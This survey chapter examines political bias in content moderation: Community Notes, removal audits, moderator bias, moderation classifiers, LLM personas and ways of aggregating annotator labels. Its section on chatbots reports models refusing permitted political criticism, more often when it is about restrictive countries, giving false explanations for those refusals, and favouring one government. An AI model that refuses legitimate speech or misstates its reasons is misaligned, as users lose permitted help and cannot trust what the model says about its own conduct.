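They answer the second objection, that Democratic contributors were targeting Republicans unfairly, by comparing proposed notes with published ones. If the objection were right, many of those contributors' notes should have failed with raters on the other side, and the share of notes on Republicans' posts should have fallen between proposal and publication. It rose instead, because 10.4 percent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts were published, compared with 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts. Joe Biden's account attracted 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 were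 published.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which reuses the same notes, counts 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic accounts behind the posts. That is about 0.75 helpful notes per Republican account and 0.28 per Democratic one, so the gap doesn't come from a larger number of Republican accounts in the data. It could still come partly from differences in how many people saw the posts, because contributors can only correct posts they see. The random sample gives a post seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by ten million. If Republicans' posts reached more people in those months, they would have drawn more notes even at the same rate of error. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers identify a user's party. Their two main methods give ratios of 1.7 and 2.1 when used alone.

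Requiring agreement from both sides doesn't remove every effect of partisanship. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, contributors judge opponents' posts more negatively and tend to call notes by opposing contributors unhelpful. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the system sorted notes almost perfectly when every rater rated every note. When raters chose what to rate, its errors depended on their choices, and it did better if they sought out notes from the other side. These findings don't show that the errors favour Democrats. But the raters are volunteers, and if the right-leaning ones were more moderate than the left-leaning ones, raters from both sides would agree more easily on notes against Republicans.

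The published notes also leave out much of the speech that is hardest to judge. According to the review, accurate notes are less likely to be rated helpful on more polarising subjects. The 2.3 ratio therefore describes posts that people on both sides agreed were misleading. It is decent evidence that Republicans on X posted more of those, but weak evidence about slogans or insults on which the two sides would never agree.

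### Adjusting for what people posted

Other researchers start with the recorded removals and test whether a partisan gap remains when they compare similar content. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) collected 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos in January 2018. When they checked again in June, 4.20 percent of the comments under right-leaning videos had disappeared, compared with 2.35 percent under left-leaning videos.

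Comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words and slurs, and the videos had more dislikes and were more often false. The researchers combined such features into a propensity score, the probability that a comment with those features sits under a right-leaning video. They matched comments with similar scores from each side and compared how many had disappeared. After matching, the estimated removal rates were 2.52 percent on the right and 2.51 percent on the left. Comments were still more likely to disappear if the channel was ideologically extreme (3.57 against 2.36 percent) or the video was false (3.32 against 1.17 percent).

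That result depends on the adjustments not reflecting political bias themselves. If liberal users had disliked right-leaning videos en masse and reported the comments under them, matching on dislikes would remove part of the bias that conservatives complain of. The falsehood ratings raise the same problem, since they come from the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. Jiang and colleagues simulated the effect of bias in those ratings. A slight bias left the result unchanged, but if the fact-checkers had been strongly biased against conservatives, the corrected data would have shown a bias against right-leaning videos in moderation too.

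The study also can't identify who removed a comment, which could have been YouTube's software, a human moderator, the video's owner or the commenter. It doesn't measure the commenter's politics either. The labels "left" and "right" describe the channel, so a liberal's comment swearing at a conservative broadcaster is counted as "right". Comments that YouTube removed before the first visit in January are missing from the data, which matters if automated filters act quickly.

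The 2020 paper on independence and separation isn't a replication because it uses the same comments. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) isn't one either. It cites the finding to help explain why its data, collected around a 2024 presidential debate, contained fewer comments from one side's channels than from the other's.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts by US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, weighting each post by the engagement it received. Before the riot, removed posts had roughly the same partisan mix as posts that stayed up. Around the riot, removals fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages. A constant bias among moderators would have skewed the earlier removals too, so something changed in January. Right-leaning pages may have posted more content that broke the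 rules, or Facebook may have tightened enforcement against them, and the removal data are consistent with both explanations.

Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* reviewed work of this kind and found little empirical evidence that platforms moderate conservatives disproportionately because of their views. It also criticizes Meta and X for restricting researchers' access to data. The lack of evidence for bias is therefore less reassuring than it would be if outsiders could inspect the removed posts and the reasons for removing them.

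### Sorting deserved removals from mistakes

Researchers who can't see what platforms removed can survey users instead. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 Americans, oversampling conservatives, racial minorities and LGBTQ people. They asked respondents whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

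Thirty-four percent of conservatives said they had had content removed, compared with 25 percent of moderates and 30 percent of liberals. After adjustment for age, race and other traits, conservatives' odds were 1.77 times those of moderates, but the confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 3.01, so the true difference could be tiny. Forty-six percent of transgender people reported content removals, compared with 26 percent of cisgender people. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly on content removal, but Black participants had 2.5 times the odds of having lost an account. Conservatives' odds of having lost an account were 2.9 times those of moderates, and transgender people's were 4 times those of others.

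A total of 207 people from the three groups then described what had been removed. Conservatives had mostly lost posts that were offensive or allegedly so, misinformation, adult content or hate speech. Transgender people had lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms classified as adult, posts criticising groups such as men or white people, and posts about being transgender or queer. Black participants had often lost posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives' removals were often consistent with the rules, while the other two groups' removals were more often mistakes or fell into grey areas.

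This is a good reason not to treat three similar-looking gaps as the same problem. But the survey can't show how many removals were mistakes. People who post more have more posts that could be removed, and people who accept that they broke a rule would answer no. The researchers also had only the participants' descriptions, not the posts.

They also disclose that they are all liberal and put the concerns of oppressed groups first. Two of them sorted the answers, and a conservative might have classified some of the posts criticising men or white people as hate speech. They say they tried to sort the answers without regard to participants' politics, but liberals and conservatives disagree about which removals are deserved, and only liberals made that judgment here.

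### Moderators who take sides

The evidence for biased enforcement is better where volunteers moderate. Each of Reddit's thousands of communities has its own unpaid moderators. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, inferred political leanings from comments and the commenters' networks, using a dataset that covered the removed comments of 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that conflicted with their own politics.

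*Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) reports a small gap between the average user, who scored 58, and the average moderator, who scored 62, on a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat. In an interview for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Huang said that biased moderation "is not limited to any one side". If moderators everywhere favour their own side but more of them are on the left, conservatives will still lose more comments overall.

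Because Reddit's moderators differ in their politics, this design can show that the side that loses comments changes with the moderator, which a single company's records can't. A difference in behaviour between liberals and conservatives would not by itself explain this pattern. It could still arise without biased moderators, because people who enter a hostile community may go there to pick a fight. Outsiders would then break more rules whichever side they came from.

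Experiments can address that by giving every participant the same kinds of comments to moderate. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes a series in which participants whose identity was closely tied to their political cause deleted about 13 to 18 percent more of the comments that opposed their side than of those that supported it. The difference was 0 to 9 percent for less committed participants. They seemed to object to the substance of the comments more than to offensive wording. The participants weren't trained moderators working from a rulebook, so the figures don't apply to a company's staff.

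Moderators can also be biased even if that bias accounts for few removals. Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, studied a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters, where users accused the moderators of bias. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, moderators acted more often against unpopular views, but the effect was negligible compared with the total amount of moderation.

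### Removal records as training data

Developers can also use a moderation record as a large set of free training labels for a classifier, marking every removed post as harmful and every surviving post as acceptable. Platforms have their own logs. Outsiders can save posts as they appear and check later which ones are gone, as *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) did to collect 263,657 removed items from 100 Reddit communities. Either way, the classifier is trained on the outcome of moderation, with no information about which of the four causes produced it.

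"Removed" is a poor label because a tweet can disappear when Twitter deletes it, when Twitter suspends the account, or when the writer deletes it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) analyses these cases separately, but a simple check for missing tweets would merge them. A suspension also removes an account's harmless tweets. If both groups in Mosleh's sample had tweeted equally often, and a developer had labelled everything from the suspended accounts as harmful, an ordinary tweet with #Trump2020 would have been more than four times as likely to get that label as one with #VoteBidenHarris2020. The classifier could then learn to treat #Trump2020 itself as a sign of harm.

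The label "acceptable" fails in a different way because many posts that stayed up were never reviewed. Suppose Camps A and B each post 50 violations of a neutral rule, and moderators see only what users report. Users report 80 percent of A's violations and 40 percent of B's, and the moderators judge every report correctly. They remove 40 posts from A and 20 from B, so the training data labels 10 of A's violations and 30 of B's as acceptable. A classifier trained on this record would learn that most of B's violations are acceptable, even though both camps broke the rule equally often and the moderators made no mistakes.

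Using the classifier can then preserve the error. If moderators review only what it flags, they can correct its false positives but will rarely see the violations it misses, so B's 30 posts keep their labels. The people who lost posts may also say less afterwards, which would leave later datasets with fewer of their acceptable posts to balance the removed ones. Huang and colleagues found that users became less politically vocal in a community after moderators removed their comments there.

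Datasets that contain only surviving text also reflect the partisan difference in moderation. The 2026 study of YouTube collected comments about a month after they were posted and describes them as the "surviving" discourse. A language model trained on such comments would learn from a conversation from which moderators and channel owners had already removed comments.

Some user flags now come from AI accounts, which X began allowing to write Community Notes in late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that raters found 18.0 percent of these notes helpful, compared with 8.9 percent of those written by people. If the models behind those accounts are more likely to challenge one party's posts, a classifier trained on the notes could learn the same tendency, even though people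 rated them.

Developers can correct part of this by recording who removed each post and why, and by leaving out posts deleted by their writers and harmless posts from suspended accounts. Jiang and colleagues ask platforms to preserve removed content so that outsiders can check it. Moderators can also label a random sample of posts that nobody reported and no classifier flagged, which would have turned up some of Camp B's 30 missed violations. This is expensive when violations are rare, since most of the sample will be harmless. Random sampling also corrects only for differences in who reported what. If the people labelling the sample share a political lean, the new labels will reflect it too.

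## Political asymmetries in trained classifiers and chatbots

If skewed labels or removal records produce a skewed classifier, outsiders can look for the skew without seeing the training data. They can send the classifier text from or about different political groups and compare how often it flags each. With a chatbot, they can compare refusals. Researchers who have tried this have found large differences between systems and between the groups a text is about, but surprisingly little evidence on whether classifiers favour the left or the right.

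### Gaps in flag rates

The simplest measure of a skew is the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between two groups' flag rates:

difference = | P(flagged | left) − P(flagged | right) |

If a classifier flags 12 percent of the comments from a left-wing forum and 8 percent of those from a right-wing one, the difference is 0.04. The difference is an absolute value, so it would also be 0.04 if the two percentages were swapped. A value of 0 means that the classifier passes the independence test that Jiang and colleagues described.

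The conditional version compares only comments that share some feature L that could justify a flag, such as containing an insult:

conditional difference = | P(flagged | left, L) − P(flagged | right, L) |

Suppose that 30 percent of the left-wing comments and 20 percent of the right-wing ones contain insults, and that the classifier flags 40 percent of the insulting comments from each side and nothing else. The plain difference in flag rates is 0.04 (12 percent minus 8 percent), but the difference conditional on whether a comment contains an insult is 0.

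### An audit of four commercial services

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) applied both measures to OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and a classifier from the AI company Clarifai. For politics, the researchers collected 1,147 comments from openly partisan Reddit communities, such as r/Democrats and r/Socialism, and three graduate students labelled each comment left-leaning or right-leaning. The students' kappa was 0.959, so people seem to agree much more easily on a comment's political side than on whether it is harmful. For gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, the researchers used comments from Jigsaw labelled by the group mentioned.

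All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation rather than ideology. For OpenAI's service, the gap between comments about heterosexual people and those about people of other orientations was 0.132, compared with 0.074 for gender and 0.051 for ethnicity. Achara and Chhabra plot the ideology gap but don't give a number for it, and an absolute difference can't show which side the services flagged more. The sample was also too small to detect a small lean. If half the comments were left-leaning and a service flagged a fifth of the comments from each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 percentage points.

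The gaps for ideology and sexual orientation also measure different things. The Reddit labels describe the opinion a comment expresses, while the Jigsaw labels describe the people it mentions. Comments that mention gay people may well be attacks more often than comments that mention heterosexual people, in which case a good classifier would flag them more often.

Even a precise figure for the ideological gap wouldn't show whether a service is biased, because, as with removals, one side's comments may break the rules more often. A gap of zero wouldn't show it either, because if one side's comments were more abusive and the service more lenient toward that side, the two effects could cancel out. The conditional measure is meant to deal with this, but Achara and Chhabra condition on whether another classifier rated a comment's language about a group as negative. Both "The Conservatives have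 wrecked the economy" and a death threat could get that rating.

Google's service scored as the fairest of the four, with gaps close to those of a baseline that flagged comments at random. But it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others, and a service that flagged everything would have no gap. The ranking also depends on the threshold. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer by their measures and Google's service became less fair.

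Another of their tests suggests that tone has a large effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite the comments, which often made them more polite. OpenAI's service then passed about 65 percent of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged, although the researchers judged that only 16 of a sample of 100 harmful comments had become harmless. A forum whose members express the same hostility in milder words would presumably get fewer flags, whatever its politics.

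The results also come from old software. The audit used OpenAI's text-moderation-007 model, but OpenAI has since released a newer one, and Perspective is about to shut down.

### Identical sentences about different groups

Researchers can avoid the base-rate problem by writing the test sentences themselves. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, filled in templates such as "All [group] are a plague on society" with the names of 125 groups, 17 of them ideological. They varied the insult, wrote "some" instead of "all" in half the sentences, and added calls to action to most of them. The full set, including positive and neutral sentences for comparison, had over 1.3 million sentences. Since every group appeared in the same sentences, a difference in scores can't be due to one group behaving worse.

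They tested Perspective, two moderation services (from OpenAI and the French company Mistral), and four general language models prompted to rate hate speech. The table gives the average scores of six of these seven systems for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
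| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

The seventh system, Mistral Large, gave the sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.739. Part of the variation between systems on identical text, which Fasching and Lelkes stress, comes from their different scales. Mistral's moderation service seems to flag anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, while the general models rated text from 1 to 10. An average of 0.417 is therefore much closer to OpenAI's threshold than to Mistral's.

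Comparing two groups within one system is safer, and in that comparison OpenAI's service stands out for rating the same insults as far more hateful when they were about Christians than when they were about a political group. Its hate category covers religion but not political belief, so the gap may be intended. The systems as a whole showed a similar pattern, with average scores of 0.822 for hateful sentences about sexual orientation and 0.786 for those about race, but only 0.557 for those about ideology.

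The general models sometimes applied different cut-offs to different groups. Mistral Large tended to switch from "safe" to "flag" at a score of around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", but around 0.5 for Asians. An operator who sees only the scores would miss the difference.

The systems disagreed even more about praise than about insults. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. OpenAI's moderation service scored praise of white nationalists at 0.02, and Mistral's scored it above 0.99. Mistral's service may be treating the group's name as the sign of harm. That is defensible for white nationalists, since some platforms forbid praising hateful ideologies. But the service also gave positive sentences about Republicans an average score above 0.1, and it is hard to see what harm those sentences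 would do.

Fasching and Lelkes included Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives among their groups, as well as insulting names for both sides. Their data could be used to test whether these systems protect one side more, but the paper reports no overall comparison of the two sides.

The test also gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so their scores depend on how each model applied the term. Some of the supposedly hateful sentences were mild, such as the claim that a group is too sensitive, and a low score for those might be correct. But the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the differences between the models. In a trial with ten different prompts, each general model's scores were almost perfectly consistent across prompts, with an alpha above 0.9.

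### Changing the politics of the training text

Auditing a trained classifier can reveal a political asymmetry but not its source. To investigate the source, researchers can train several classifiers that differ only in the politics of their training text.

In 2020, Wich and colleagues made three versions of a hate speech dataset by replacing its harmless examples with left-wing, right-wing or politically neutral tweets, all labelled harmless. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, the classifier trained on the right-wing version had a significantly lower F1 than the other two. This may be because the right-wing tweets shared vocabulary with the hateful examples, making the two classes harder to tell apart. In the survey's view, treating political tweets as only harmless is unconvincing. If some of the right-wing tweets were hateful, the experiment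 measured the effect of wrong labels as much as the effect of politics.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave copies of a language model extra training on left-wing or right-wing news and Reddit posts, which had no harm labels. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech from the same labelled examples. The copies differed in which targets they detected hate speech against. The left-wing copies detected an attack on Muslims that the right-wing copies missed. The right-wing copies detected a sneer at a "typical White guy" and a call to burn down the Vatican and Israel, which the left-wing copies missed.

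Feng and colleagues picked these examples because the copies disagreed, so they don't show how often copies disagree. They do show that a classifier's political bias can come from a source other than its annotators. A company could recruit a perfectly balanced panel of annotators and still get a biased classifier if the underlying language model was trained on politically lopsided text.

Deciding which copies were wrong is harder. Another example is a comment that says same-sex marriage is impossible and that those who think otherwise deserve pity and God's mercy. The dataset labels it as hate speech, and the left-wing copies did too. Many religious readers would call it a statement of belief, and by their standard the right-wing copies were right not to label it as hate speech.

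These experiments are dated because they used models much smaller than most current guard models. Companies also don't usually train a model on one side's text alone, so the effect in a commercial product is probably weaker.

### Models told to judge as a partisan

When a classifier is a language model, an operator can try to change its politics with a one-sentence instruction to judge as a particular kind of person. Whether this works matters to developers, because a model that could convincingly judge as a conservative and then as a socialist would be a cheap substitute for a politically balanced panel of annotators.

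Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models take the Political Compass Test while playing personas from a collection of 200,000 invented descriptions. The test is a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, they picked 100 personas from each corner of the compass and had the model judge content as each persona. The table shows the share of 10,000 texts that each of three models labelled as hate speech.

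| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 28.9% | 31.5% | 29.1% |
| Authoritarian left | 30.2% | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Libertarian right | 30.2% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Libertarian left | 31.3% | 36.7% | 32.5% |

All three models flagged the most text when given libertarian-left personas, by up to 5 percentage points. The difference wasn't simply between left and right, because Qwen flagged slightly less with authoritarian-left personas than with authoritarian-right ones. Average accuracy with personas was within 1.3 percentage points of accuracy without them, so an operator who checked only accuracy would not notice that the models were making different mistakes. The larger Llama model caught 83.5 percent of the hateful texts with libertarian-left personas, compared with 73.8 percent with authoritarian-right ones.

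The personas also agreed more with others from their own corner than with those from opposing corners, especially in the larger models. On 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups such as communists and conservatives, Civelli and colleagues found that personas tended to defend their own side and play down harm to the other. All the posts were labeled hateful, so the test could detect only attacks that a persona failed to flag, not whether a conservative persona would also flag fair criticism of conservatives.

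In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models and found that personas had a modest effect on "hate" verdicts. A persona could move one model's economic position from −7.4 to +6.9 on the compass's scale of −10 to +10. But when the persona or its politics changed, the average probability of a "hate" verdict varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. Variation of that size could still push many borderline texts over a threshold of 0.5.

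Their measure also averages over texts about ten groups, none of them political, so it could miss the most partisan kind of change. If a persona became stricter about attacks on white people and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the two changes could cancel out.

The models treated groups unevenly even without a persona. The largest Gemma model caught 96 percent of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people but only 60 percent of those about Christians. It also raised more false alarms about LGBTQ+ people. If half the texts about each group were hateful, as the scores suggest, the precision figures imply that it flagged about two thirds of the harmless texts about LGBTQ+ people, compared with a quarter of those about Christians. Its AUC was nearly the same for both groups (0.74 and 0.75), so it was about equally good at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones. But it was much more likely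 to label a text hateful if the text was about LGBTQ+ people, which gave both groups grounds for complaint.

A change of verdict under a political persona might also have little to do with politics. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave models personas based on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen personality types. One small Qwen model gave opposite verdicts on 63 percent of a set of tweets when it played two types that differ in only one of four traits. The tweets were all either hateful or merely offensive, so few were easy to classify. Even so, the persona descriptions were irrelevant to the task, and no plausible difference between the two personalities could justify nearly so many changed verdicts. Researchers who study partisan personas need a comparison like this to distinguish political effects from the general instability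 of small models.

For now, personas look like a poor replacement for partisan annotators. Civelli and colleagues report mostly high agreement between personas with different political positions, whereas Democrats and Republicans in the YouTube study agreed about abortion comments barely more than expected by chance. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but a panel of personas could easily lead a developer to think the public agrees.

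### Chatbots asked to criticise governments

A chatbot can treat political speech unevenly even without a separate classifier, because its developers have trained it to refuse some requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether such refusals follow the censorship laws of the country a request is about. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and the study included one of Meta's models, but Meta had no role in the study.

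In March 2026 the Board sent requests about ten jurisdictions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the jurisdictions enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The requests about each jurisdiction covered four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution and the government as a whole.

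The Board used seven prompts. Two asked for political criticism, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the target. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to satirise it in a limerick. The Board ran each test five times, for a maximum of 14,000 responses, and obtained 13,524 after technical failures. Automatic classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and answers, counting a limerick that only flattered its target as a refusal. The classifiers matched human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

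The Board switched off the cloud providers' external safety filters, so the study measures the models' own refusals. A finished chatbot with a guard model in front of it could refuse more.

On average, the models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. These figures come from two of the seven prompts, or at most 4,000 responses. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, because there were only ten places to compare.

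Some of the models showed no gap at all.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (version 4.5) | 16% | 59% |

These figures come from the Board's text. A separate table on Taiwan contradicts some of them, apparently because its rows are mislabelled. The numbers beside Gemini 3 Flash in that table average to the text's rate for DeepSeek-V3.

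Models often gave false explanations for refusing. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president, its stated rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made the flyer every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer about the King of Thailand, citing laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from an Australian internet address and Thai law doesn't apply in Australia.

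The cause of the gap is unknown, as the Board acknowledges. Developers may have given in to governments or tried to avoid legal trouble. The models may also have learned the pattern from training text in which criticism of the Thai king often appears alongside reports of arrests. Or the refusals may be meant to protect the user. In the flyer prompt, the user first says that there is a protest in the country, and handing out such a flyer is much riskier in Riyadh than in London. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation, but a developer who wanted to avoid helping protesters would produce the same result.

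The censorship explanation fits Taiwan poorly. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities. Some models may have learned to avoid topics related to the dispute between Taiwan and China, regardless of what Taiwanese law allows.

The legal setting made no significant difference to the other kinds of request. The models refused 41 percent of the opinion questions for both groups of places, and over 90 percent of the requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57 percent came with reasoning that mentioned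 risk, compared with 12 percent of those for permissive places. A user who saw only "no" could easily mistake a safety warning for approval of the government.

Some of the chatbots' opinions look like favouritism. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, favoured the authorities in all 60 of its answers to the opinion questions about China. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its answers about China but only 2 percent of those about Turkey, another restrictive country. General caution would not explain that difference.

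### How a request is framed

How a user raises a political subject can matter as much as the subject. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld and half from a list of topics sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They used a language model to turn this material into blunt, explicit requests, which they gave to seven models. They then asked each model, in neutral terms, whether it could answer questions about the same topics.

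All seven models refused far less often when the question was neutral. The refusal rate fell from 37 to 7 percent for GPT-4o, from 32 to 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 26 to 12 percent for a version of DeepSeek R1. The smallest Llama model's rate fell from 63 to 27 percent, but the researchers excluded from the calculation the 87 percent of its replies to neutral questions that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

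Yadav and colleagues reasonably count a refusal of the neutral question as censorship, because the question is harmless. But the fall from 37 to 7 percent doesn't show that politics caused the other refusals, because the rewording removed both the original request and its political charge. A model could sensibly refuse to write a tirade against a minority but still answer questions about that minority.

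The models complied most often with prompts about the United States and France and least often with prompts about China and Russia. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusals don't differ across countries, apparently because models that refused often for one country tended to refuse often for the others. The Board's evidence on countries is stronger because the Board changed only the names in a fixed prompt. Yadav and colleagues had a language model write new prompts for each country, so the prompts may have been harsher for some countries.

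They also ran the explicit prompts through a guard model, Llama Guard 3, which classified 44 percent of them as unsafe. GPT-4o refused 37 percent of the same prompts. Putting the guard in front of GPT-4o would therefore block some political requests that GPT-4o would have answered. The Board's test could not have detected these refusals because its filters were off.

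## Turning many annotators' labels into training data

A classifier can pick up a political lean from its underlying language model, but it also learns from its labels, so a developer has to decide what to do when annotators disagree. Six of the ten annotators called the courthouse post harmful. One method would train the classifier to label the post harmful, another to rate it 60 percent harmful, and a third to predict that these six people object to such posts.

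### Majority vote

The usual method is to give each post the label that most of its annotators chose. This works well if every post has a true label and annotators make their mistakes independently. If each of five annotators is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time, and a larger panel would be right more often.

Political speech can break both assumptions. A post may have no true label, and annotators who admire a movement will tend to label every attack on it the same way. Adding annotators then gives a more precise measure of opinion, but not necessarily a more correct label.

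*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority labels can also contradict each other. Different people label different posts, so two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels even if every annotator treats the phrase consistently. Small panels make this common. If 40 percent of the annotator pool would call a post harmful, a random panel of five will produce a majority for "harmful" 32 percent of the time.

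Panels with an even number of members also need a rule for ties. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use a collection of African-language posts, some of which had four annotators. When two of the four chose "hate" and the other two agreed on another label, the post counted as hate.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the true label while allowing for annotators' errors. Their algorithm starts with a guess, such as the majority labels. It estimates how often each annotator catches the posts currently labelled harmful and how often that annotator wrongly flags the others. It then recalculates the probability that each post is harmful, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. For a single post, the calculation multiplies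 the prior odds by one ratio per annotator:

odds(harmful | votes) = odds(harmful) × ∏ P(vote | harmful) / P(vote | acceptable)

This method works well when there is a correct answer, as when several doctors diagnose the same patient. With political posts, it can wrongly rate a consistent minority as bad annotators. Suppose ten people label 100 posts. They all agree that 20 are harmful and 60 are acceptable. The remaining 20 attack a political movement, and six annotators call all of them harmful while the other four call them all acceptable.

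By majority vote, 40 posts are harmful, so the six annotators look perfect and the four seem to miss half of all harmful posts. When the algorithm recalculates, each "acceptable" vote from the four only halves the odds that a disputed post is harmful. Each "harmful" vote from the six multiplies the odds by about 100, even if the algorithm assumes that they wrongly flag 1 percent of acceptable posts. The algorithm becomes nearly certain that the disputed posts are harmful, although only 60 percent of the annotators labeled them that way. If six of the ten annotators had come from the other camp, the same algorithm would have labeled the 20 disputed posts acceptable and given the four who called them harmful a false positive rate of 25 percent.

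The four annotators might really have been careless. If they had skimmed long posts, and the 20 disputed posts were long, their labels would look exactly the same. The method therefore suits prescriptive annotation, where someone can check the labels against the rule, much better than it suits annotation that asks for opinions.

A gentler correction adjusts for how strict each annotator is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model from educational testing to separate "true output quality" from raters' habits, such as severity. They demonstrate it on ratings of summaries, but a similar correction might help with the pattern Solomon and colleagues found, in which both parties had similar priorities but Democrats wanted to remove more. It would help less with annotators who are strict about attacks on Christians and lenient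 about attacks on Muslims, because their severity depends on the target. The correction also requires a neutral level of severity. If the developer uses the panel's average, that level will be stricter for a panel with more Democrats.

### Soft labels

A developer can also stop looking for a single answer and train the classifier on the annotators' split. If p is the share of annotators who called a post harmful and q is the probability of "harmful" that the model gives, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

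loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Training adjusts the model to reduce this number. A hard label sets p to 1 or 0, while the soft label for the courthouse post sets it to 0.6.

| Model's answer (q) | Loss with the hard label "harmful" | Loss with the soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model's answer approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward greater confidence. With the soft label of 0.6, an answer of 0.95 has a higher loss than an answer of 0.40, although 0.95 is on the majority's side. The slope of the loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), where q is the model's answer and p is the soft label. The slope is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest at 0.6.

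The lowest loss any model can reach on this post is 0.67, the entropy of a 60–40 split. Some developers subtract that amount and use the remainder, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same prediction minimizes both losses. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses the divergence with HateXplain's three labels, where two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" become target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, with 0 for "normal".

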